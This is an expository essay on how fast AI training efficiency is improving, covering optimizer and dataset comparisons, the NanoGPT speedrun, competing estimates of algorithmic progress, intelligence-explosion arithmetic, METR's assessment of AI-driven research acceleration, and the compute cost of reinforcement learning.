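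Small errors matter a great deal in these tests because, where loss falls as C⁻⁰·⁰⁵, a 2 per cent difference in loss corresponds to a 40 per cent difference in compute. Batch size can also change how optimizers rank. Two variants of AdamW beat Muon in *Benchmarking Optimizers*, and Wen and colleagues suspect this was largely because the paper's most carefully tuned runs used small batches.

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports that AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach the target loss, and 2.01 times as much as a new variant. The scaling exponents were nearly identical, so the gain should be about the same at other scales. Across the controlled tests, standard Muon cut compute by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6 for models of around a billion parameters. A twofold gain from Muon alone therefore looks too high, and the gain for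 models a hundred times larger is still uncertain.

### Better recipes or better text?

A model's loss depends partly on how predictable the text is, so comparing losses on one collection of text cannot show how much a better collection helps. Patel and Han therefore scored models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets. Each model used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough to train about 300 million parameters at Chinchilla proportions.

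At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the change in datasets gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the change in recipes gave 3.7. Separate, additive effects for dataset and recipe explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores, so a newer recipe helped about as much with old text as with new. If the gains multiply, the 2025 combination of dataset and recipe was about 44 times as efficient as the 2019 one.

The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and include changes to the optimiser, normalisation and position encoding. The datasets changed even more. OpenWebText, from 2019, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on scrapes of the whole web. Its makers trained a classifier to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model, so fewer FLOP go to text that would improve it little.

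Other evidence suggests a smaller gain from better training text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, although the best new one was reportedly ten times as efficient. The measured gain also depends on the test, since educational pages probably help more with exam-style questions than with predicting ordinary web text.

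Patel and Han think work on models, like FlashAttention, mainly made larger runs possible, so they warn against concluding that it mattered less. As developers added parameters, chips and longer contexts, gradients grew out of control, memory ran out and training became too slow. Many innovations removed those obstacles without saving much compute at small scale. A compute-equivalent gain measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP therefore doesn't include the benefit of making a 10²⁶ FLOP run possible.

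The gain from better text may also be smaller in large models. A small model can store little information, so it benefits when developers remove poor text. A large model can store much more, and strict filtering may leave so little text that developers have to repeat it dozens of times. Patel and Han think a larger, less selective collection could then work better. Their factor of 12, though good evidence about small models, is therefore weak evidence about frontier ones.

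### Many small gains in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants start from a model with 124 million parameters and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight H100s. They may change almost anything except the text. Entrants cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about three minutes by January 2025. The table shows some of the larger steps in Jordan's record of the contest.

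| Change | Minutes before | Minutes after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate and rotary position encoding | 45 | 31.4 | 30% |
| Muon | 31.4 | 24.9 | 21% |
| New activation function, normalisation within attention and other changes | 22.3 | 15.2 | 32% |
| FlexAttention with a 64,000-token context instead of full attention over 1,024 tokens | 7.2 | 5.0 | 30% |
| Attention window that widens during training | 5.0 | 4.7 | 7% |

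Most of the improvement came from the model learning more from each token. The number of training tokens fell nearly 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, while the training time fell 15-fold, so the chips were processing only about 10 per cent more tokens per second than at the start.

Progress then came in much smaller steps. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and fell by a fifth over the next three months. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists the individual changes. The old record was re-timed at 180.8 seconds, and the next 25 changes brought it down to 132.2 seconds. The average change saved 1.2 per cent, and none saved more than 3.6 per cent. Nineteen of them saved less than 2 per cent each but together account for about half of the improvement.

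Some of these steps run the same calculations faster instead of reducing the number of FLOP. A newer version of the PyTorch software saved 2.4 per cent this way. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that made a similar gain by rewriting some of the GPU code, which cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds.

Large jumps are still possible. In October 2026, Brunborg reduced the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints retrieved from n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. This change improved the time more than all the others since the start of 2025 combined. It may help much less in a large model, which can learn common sequences of words without the hints.

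Much of the speedrun's gain seems to have carried over to a model twelve times as large. Jordan scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, for $233. An earlier reproduction had cost $576, or 2.5 times as much. In the small model, the same version was about 3.5 times as fast as the original, although the two comparisons use different tests. Jordan expects some tricks not to scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network.

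### Saving tokens without saving FLOP

A method that helps a model learn more from each token may also need more arithmetic per token. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both effects for Attention Latent Feedback, which changes the transformer so that its early layers can use what the later layers computed for the previous token. The early layers of a standard transformer don't have access to those results.

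When a finished model writes text, giving its early layers the later layers' results from the previous token adds only about 1.1 per cent more work, because the model has already processed that token. Training is harder because the computer processes all the tokens of a text at the same time, so the later layers' results aren't ready when the early layers need them. Xiong and colleagues therefore run the text through the network twice, so that the second pass can use results from the first. They do this only in the last quarter of training, which multiplies the total training compute by 1.253.

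They tested the method on mixture-of-experts models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 1.6 billion, a standard model needed 1.38 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. The saving in compute is much smaller:

**1.38 ÷ 1.253 ≈ 1.10**

Even this gain of 10 per cent applies only if the standard model has to stay the same size. A developer without that limit could get about the same result by spending the extra FLOP on a larger standard model trained on more text. Attention Latent Feedback is therefore most useful to a developer who is short of fresh text or needs to keep the finished model small.

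## How fast is training getting more efficient?

Estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result vary widely. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI compared the published figures for pretraining and found that they ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their margins of error. Researchers mostly make these estimates in one of two ways. Those who fit a scaling law that includes the date have found a little under threefold a year, while those who track the least compute that has produced a fixed test score have found 16- to 60-fold.

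### A scaling law with the date in it

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, added the date to the Chinchilla formula. They assumed that methods improve at a steady rate, so that a model from year Y performs like a larger model trained on more text with the methods of a reference year, Y₀. Its N parameters and D tokens then count as

**N × exp(p(Y − Y₀)) parameters and D × exp(q(Y − Y₀)) tokens**

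where exp(x) is e raised to the power x, and p and q are the yearly rates of improvement. With these effective amounts in place of N and D, the formula becomes

**L = E + (A/Nᵅ) × exp(−αp(Y − Y₀)) + (B/Dᵝ) × exp(−βq(Y − Y₀))**

Effective parameters double every (ln 2)/p years and effective tokens every (ln 2)/q years. Training compute is about 6ND, so the two growth rates add, and effective compute doubles every (ln 2)/(p + q) years. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 21 months and effective tokens every 14 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

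Ho and colleagues collected the losses of more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, and had all the necessary details for 231 of them. Their main analysis used at most three models from any one paper. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and preferred one that left out E, which the data could not determine precisely. That version gave a doubling time for effective compute of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed for a given loss fell 2.7-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.8- to 6.3-fold).

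Small differences in such a rate grow large over time. Ho and colleagues' total of 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023 corresponds to a doubling every 7.5 months. A doubling every 8.4 months would give about 7,400-fold over nine years, and the two ends of the interval would give 190-fold and 17 million-fold. They did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in the data. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, and they calculate that this growth accounts for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance.

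Newer models tended to use more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of date from the effect of scale. The formula assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, but versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time fitted the data almost as well. The formula also doesn't separate gains due to better methods from those due to better training text.

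### The least compute for a fixed score

In the other method, which doesn't require a scaling law, the researcher picks a test score and lists every model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The researcher then plots the logarithm of these models' training compute against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the yearly rate.

An analysis from December 2025 estimated how fast the training compute needed for a given score fell among models released between March 2023 and September 2025. It combined training compute from Epoch AI's database with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and drew a separate trend line for every fifth point on the index. Compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 57-fold (usually rounded to 60) in an average that gave more weight to the lines that seemed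 more reliable. At these rates, the compute needed halves every two to three months.

The rates from individual lines vary widely. At an index score of 45, six models released within seven months gave a rate of about 30,000-fold a year, while at a score of 50, two models released five weeks apart gave 2.1-fold. Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which many people think used more compute than they needed, lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 but left the median at 16.

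Short lines also magnify errors in the compute estimates. If a line runs through only two models seven months apart, a threefold error in one model's compute changes the yearly rate by a factor of 6.6.

### Why the estimates disagree

Both methods need a model's training compute, release date and score, and few models have all three. Missing figures reduce the data and can also distort the result. For example, OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, and may have used less compute, but it has no reliable compute figure. The line therefore starts from Grok 3, which may make the later fall in compute look steeper than it was.

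Few benchmarks can measure progress for more than a couple of years, because most models eventually score close to the maximum. Developers may also train their models towards particular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Ho thinks this justifies discounting the fast estimates only slightly, because the models also improve somewhat on other tasks.

Post-training makes the two kinds of estimate differ, because Ho and colleagues measured only pretraining, whereas scores on the Intelligence Index also reflect reinforcement learning. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to work out a trend. Neither method counts the extra inference that reasoning models use to reach their scores.

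According to Ho, Parker Whitfill raised a more basic objection to one of Ho's own papers, which assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit overstates how much each doubling of compute helps and so underestimates how fast training is getting more efficient. If developers with poor methods train the largest models, it overestimates that rate. Whitfill argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate, which Ho calls potentially devastating.

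A comparison of two OpenAI models avoids some of these problems. According to Ho, gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, used the same training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU. Ho uses the usual relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU scores to estimate that training efficiency grows two- to fivefold a year.

Ho's best guess is that all training, including post-training, gets ten times more efficient each year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50 times. At that rate, training would have become nearly a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that changes to the network could explain a gain that large, since the two models are built in broadly similar ways, and suspects that better training text contributed most. Patel and Han's experiment with old and new datasets supports this, at least for small models.

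### How much is "secret sauce"?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allowed developers to differ. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, calculated training compute as 6ND, and fitted this equation to scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of harder exam questions:

**ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + compute + period + developer + remainder**

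The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, such as better text or engineering. The remainder is specific to the individual model. Ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, so any other effect can be converted into the amount of compute that would have raised the log-odds equally.

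By this measure, shared progress between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025) had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. That doubles the odds of a correct answer, so a model that would have scored 30 per cent in the first period would score about 46 per cent in the last with the same compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain was about 3.4-fold per year. On a test of difficult mathematics, the shared gain over the whole interval was 11-fold.

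Differences between developers were larger. Small developers would have needed about 61 times as much compute to match Microsoft's results, but only 2.3 times as much to match DeepSeek's. Microsoft's figure may partly reflect its Phi models, which were trained on text generated by other models. The 6ND formula does not include the compute used to train or run those other models. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A 7.5-fold average gain is therefore a poor guide to any single model.

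Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute matters far more than methods at the frontier. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, with GPT-4.5, the best in the last, and report that the compute of the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold. Compute explains 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's.

The factor of 5,000 between the training compute of Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 looks much too high. Llama 2 70B took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have taken 4.2 × 10²⁷, more than four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 76 times as much as Llama 2 70B. That estimate comes from test scores and may be too low, but it is unlikely to be 60 times too low. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size, so any 6ND figure for it must rest on guesses. An overestimate of its compute would also explain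 why the regression makes GPT-4.5 look inefficient for an OpenAI model.

Even a 76-fold rise in compute is ten times the shared gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, compute would account for 68 per cent of the two combined, compared with 81 per cent for a 5,000-fold rise. The study's conclusion that compute contributed more at the frontier still holds, but methods contributed more than the study suggests.

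Away from the frontier, the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell quickly. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest training runs that reached 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for lucky guesses. The compute required fell 50-fold in about two years among major developers. It fell nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included, but Mertens and colleagues mention this figure only briefly and don't show the underlying results.

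### Catching up and moving ahead

Estimates of efficiency growth that describe the average model are low, and most of those that follow the model reaching a fixed score with the least training compute are much higher.

| Estimate | Period | What it follows | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Average model, by loss | 2.7 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 2022–2025 | Average model, by MMLU-Pro score | 3.4 |
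| Mertens and colleagues, major developers | 2023–2025 | Cheapest model above a fixed score | About 7 |
| Mertens and colleagues, all developers | 2023–2025 | Cheapest model above a fixed score | About 90 |
| December 2025 analysis | 2023–2025 | Cheapest model above a fixed score | 16–57 |
| Ho's guess at Epoch AI | Early 2026 | All training | 10 |

Part of the difference is statistical. If models vary 41-fold in efficiency within a single company, the most efficient of 100 models will usually need far less compute than the most efficient of ten, even when average efficiency has not changed. For this reason alone, the record for the least compute keeps falling as more developers release models. The model that sets the record may also happen to suit the test.

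A company trying to match last year's best model also has advantages. It knows that the goal is achievable and may know roughly how to reach it. It can train on text that the stronger model wrote, which gives it some of that model's ability without repeating the training that produced it. The developer of the world's best model can't do this because it has no stronger model to learn from.

Progress at the frontier is also harder to measure. Researchers would need to know how much compute older methods would have taken to match today's best model, but nobody uses those methods to train models that large. Instead, researchers usually train small models with the old methods and extrapolate their scaling curve.

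The fast rates are the relevant ones for estimating how soon a smaller company could build a model as capable as today's best. They are much less useful for predicting how quickly the best models will improve. A developer that expected a 60-fold yearly gain to apply to its next frontier run would probably see a much smaller one.

### One improvement, several rates

When an efficiency gain grows with scale, as the transformer's does, the yearly rate of improvement depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose that nobody had invented anything since the transformer and that the largest transformer run grew fivefold a year. An LSTM's compute would have to grow 9.4-fold a year to match it, according to the scaling exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured in small models. Efficiency would therefore improve 1.9-fold a year (9.4 ÷ 5) when measured against LSTMs, but not at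 all when measured against the previous year's transformer.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) works through a shorter interval with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, then uses better methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. According to the 2025 scaling curve, the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. The efficiency gain is 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3, which Davidson rounds to 3.

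The company could instead test the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, with 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain is only a factor of 2.5.

A third answer applies to a follower who wants to match the 2025 model with as little compute as possible. If the efficiency gain follows a power law in compute that passes through Davidson's two points, the 2026 methods can match that model with about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a gain of 2.1.

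| Result to match | FLOP with 2025 methods | FLOP with 2026 methods | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 model | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 |
| A 2026-style model trained at the 2025 scale | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 2.5 |
| The 2025 model | 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 |

In this example, catching up is slower than moving ahead, but the published estimates show the opposite. The high measured rates of catching up must therefore have other causes, such as learning from stronger models and selecting the model trained with the least compute.

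Estimates depend as much on the formula as on the data. In 2024, Ho and colleagues used a formula that kept the transformer's advantage roughly constant across scales, and estimated it at 6.6-fold for runs of 10²² FLOP and 7.2-fold at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues let the advantage grow with scale and got 352-fold at about 10²² FLOP.

### What if compute stopped growing?

Some researchers think that AI systems could soon do most AI research themselves. If better systems then found further improvements fast enough, progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. Whether this could happen depends in many models on one ratio:

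**r = growth rate of training efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort**

In the simplest models, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Some published estimates of r are above 1 and others are below.

Measured efficiency growth is the numerator of the ratio r, so r is too high if much of that growth came from applying a few old inventions to ever larger training runs. Ho takes this possibility seriously. If most of the measured gain comes from methods like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, efficiency may improve much more slowly once training compute stops growing.

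Ho also sees reasons to expect the opposite. Some earlier analyses assumed that efficiency improves only threefold a year. Assuming tenfold instead would roughly double r, because growth rates are compared on a logarithmic scale. Models have also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better training text explains this more easily than scale does. Ho concludes that the argument for a compute bottleneck is suggestive but rests on shaky evidence.

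Davidson agrees that growing compute inflates r, but expects the effect to be small. AI companies probably compare their methods with those of a few months or a year earlier, and training compute does not grow much in that time. Comparing successive models includes the effect of only a threefold increase in compute, while comparing today's methods with those of ten years ago includes the effect of a thousandfold or greater increase. In the example, which has a threefold increase, holding compute fixed lowers the gain from about 3 to 2.5.

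That correction could still matter. On a logarithmic scale, going from 3.3 to 2.5 cuts the growth rate by about a quarter, which would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9. These numbers are invented, and the real correction could be larger or smaller. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the results of testing new methods at the old scale, which would show how large the correction is. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale-dependent gains as only weak evidence against extrapolating from past progress, and says they could support either side of the argument about an explosion.

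*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) calculates how much the uncertainty about efficiency matters. Its model has two conditions for an intelligence explosion. AI must become able to do a growing share of research tasks, and the same chips must supply a growing amount of research work. The returns on each must exceed 1. The paper estimates them at 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for the second.

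Tadepalli then repeatedly drew random values for every input and found an explosion in 49 per cent of the draws. The share was zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it does not directly test Ho's worry about scale.

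### Is progress speeding up?

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence that efficiency progress had accelerated by 2023, though it had too little data to detect a modest change. More recent evidence comes from a single company, Anthropic, where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR's staff reviewed internal benchmark scores, training compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees.

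METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

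Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate, but this explanation no longer works when unreleased internal models are included.

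According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this properly because, as METR notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also notes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

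A doubling in the growth of ability is not the same as a doubling in the growth of efficiency. Suppose that the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, and that efficiency used to supply a share s of that growth and training compute the rest. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must make up the whole difference, so its growth rate has to rise by a factor of

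**1 + 1/s**

If efficiency supplied half of the growth, it must now be growing three times as fast as before. If it supplied two thirds, it must be growing 2.5 times as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the same range. Since these are growth rates, tripling one means cubing the yearly gain, so a company whose methods used to improve fourfold a year would now be improving them 64-fold a year. That rate is startling for a frontier developer and gives us a reason to wonder whether the index overstates the acceleration.

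Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, also estimates how much AI must be helping the researchers. Progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, progress grows as the square root of labour, so making efficiency progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easier improvements run out sooner when progress is fast. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12-fold.

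Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 per cent figure. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but Anthropic may also have expanded the compute it uses for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

**software progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵**

If research compute stayed on its old trend, AI would have to multiply labour by 3.5 to double the rate of progress. If research compute rose to twice its trend, doubling labour would be enough. After allowing for such an expansion in compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than 50 per cent of the acceleration.

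The disagreement is partly about whether extra research compute counts as an effect of AI assistance. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have good reason to buy more compute once AI had made its researchers more productive. If that purchase counts as an effect of AI assistance, one could still defend a figure close to METR's. The lower figure is the right one for estimating how fast progress would be without the extra chips.

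## How do reinforcement learning and synthetic data change the count?

The formula 6ND assumes that the training text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates the text it trains on, which adds about 2N FLOP per token to the 6N needed to learn from it. If a different model generates the text, as is common with synthetic data, the usual count excludes the compute used to generate it. Developers have relied much more on both reinforcement learning and synthetic data since 2024.

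### The FLOP in a round of reinforcement learning

In each round of reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at each task, a program scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. GRPO, a common method, compares each attempt's score with the average for the same task. If 4 of 16 attempts at a mathematics problem are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

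Writing a token takes one forward pass, or 2N FLOP. Learning from it takes a forward and a backward pass, or 6N. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, gave a model with 8 billion parameters 48 problems per round and had it write 16 attempts at each. If an attempt averages 10,000 tokens, one round takes:

- Tokens: 48 × 16 × 10,000 ≈ 7.7 million
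- Writing: 2 × 8 billion × 7.7 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP
- Learning: 6 × 8 billion × 7.7 million ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP
- Total: about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Five thousand such rounds would take 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³, almost 300 times as much. For reinforcement learning to match that, the model would have to generate and train on about 11 trillion tokens.

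The total of 8N FLOP per token applies only to attempts used to train the model. Khatri and colleagues dropped problems on which all attempts got the same score, so those attempts took 2N per token. If a developer drops half of all attempts, the average falls to 5N per generated token.

Scoring can take almost no compute, or more than everything else combined. A short program can check a number, but judging an essay usually takes another language model. If a grader with 70 billion parameters reads every attempt, it uses 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, more than twice what the 8-billion-parameter model needs for writing and learning together. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists such graders among the reasons reinforcement learning takes far more compute at leading companies than small experiments suggest. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm,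 2026) recommends that researchers report how they divided the total between writing, learning and scoring, because the same FLOP can go towards a larger model, more attempts or better grading.

### Why writing attempts leaves chips waiting

In pretraining, the whole text is available from the start, so a chip can load a parameter once and use it for thousands of tokens. When a model writes, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to read all the parameters again for every new token. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two FLOP per token, or one FLOP per byte. An H100 needs about 295 FLOP per byte to keep its multipliers busy, so it would have to generate about 300 attempts in parallel.

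GPUs often don't have enough memory for that. Each attempt needs its own store of attention data, which grows with every token. In an 8-billion-parameter model of Llama 3's design, a 10,000-token attempt needs about 1.3 gigabytes. Three hundred of them would need about 390 gigabytes, but an H100 has only 80.

Attempts also take different amounts of time. Lambert shows a Microsoft AI chart in which the median attempt took two minutes for instruction-following tasks and 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model went back and forth with its tools 249 times. Chips can sit idle while a program runs its tests or while the slowest attempt finishes. Khatri and colleagues reduced this waiting by having some GPUs generate attempts continuously while others updated the parameters, but some attempts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

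In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, though their appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent for reinforcement learning. The share of compute that a developer devotes to reinforcement learning therefore depends on whether compute is measured in chip time or FLOP. If chip time is split equally, and utilisation is 25 per cent in pretraining and 10 per cent in reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning accounts for only 29 per cent of the FLOP.

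### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, new methods made it worthwhile to use much more compute for reinforcement learning. These methods produced reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it required far less additional compute because the starting amount was so small.

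Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and still $2 million on post-training.

OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to GPT-4.5, but larger models take longer to generate attempts at tasks, every change needs testing, and good tasks take time to collect. With rivals gaining ground, especially in programming, Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result as GPT-5. SemiAnalysis reports that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all used the same base model, GPT-4o.

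tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* extrapolated from the benchmark scores of eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as its pretraining compute predicted. The model's disappointing reception therefore does not mean that pretraining had stopped working, only that reinforcement learning could achieve improvements with less compute.

Newer data from the companies support this account. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to OpenAI's release of its pretraining losses by comparing losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures:

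| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, as expected if they share a base model. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o because of better pretraining, while o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o because of post-training and longer answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the evaluation settings differed between models.

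The tenfold saving is much less certain than the direction of the effect. Epoch AI calls it a rough estimate from limited data and says it varies by benchmark. The saving is probably larger in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, than in recalling obscure facts. The estimate also leaves out the extra compute that a reasoning model uses for every answer. It describes the move from almost no reinforcement learning to a modest amount, so a developer can't expect another tenfold saving from repeating that increase.

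### How large the share has become

Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 100,000 chip-hours on H800s, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. That percentage appears to be a ratio of chip-hours, so the share in FLOP was probably lower. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it had increased its reinforcement learning compute tenfold between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

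TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) reports that Grok 4 took as much compute in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. This is hard to reconcile with estimates from Epoch AI, which warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. Epoch AI estimates that the whole training took 246 million H100-hours and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which implies an average utilisation of 57 per cent at the H100's 16-bit speed. If half of the chip time went to reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation, pretraining would have needed 104 per cent. Either xAI used 8-bit numbers for much of the work, or at least one of the figures is wrong.

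Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from a hundredth of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months. Further growth would then require much more total compute. Tripling reinforcement learning when it is 1 per cent of pretraining adds 2 per cent to the total, but tripling it when the two are equal doubles the total. Epoch AI therefore expected in 2025 that the pace could not last much more than a year.

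The evidence for 2026 is suggestive but indirect. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, said its Composer 1.5 model took more compute in reinforcement learning than its base model took in pretraining. Lambert cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training and reinforcement learning at OpenAI and Anthropic combined rose from 5 per cent of all compute in early 2024 to 55 per cent in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67 to 7 per cent.

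Those percentages cover all of the two companies' chip use, so they don't show the split within any one model. Much of the 55 per cent may be experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 per cent at its competitor MiniMax.

Reinforcement learning can take up a large share of a model's training compute without making the total large. Kaplan states that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points to a clarification that this includes reinforcement learning. A reply there notes that Anthropic's largest models may still have taken more.

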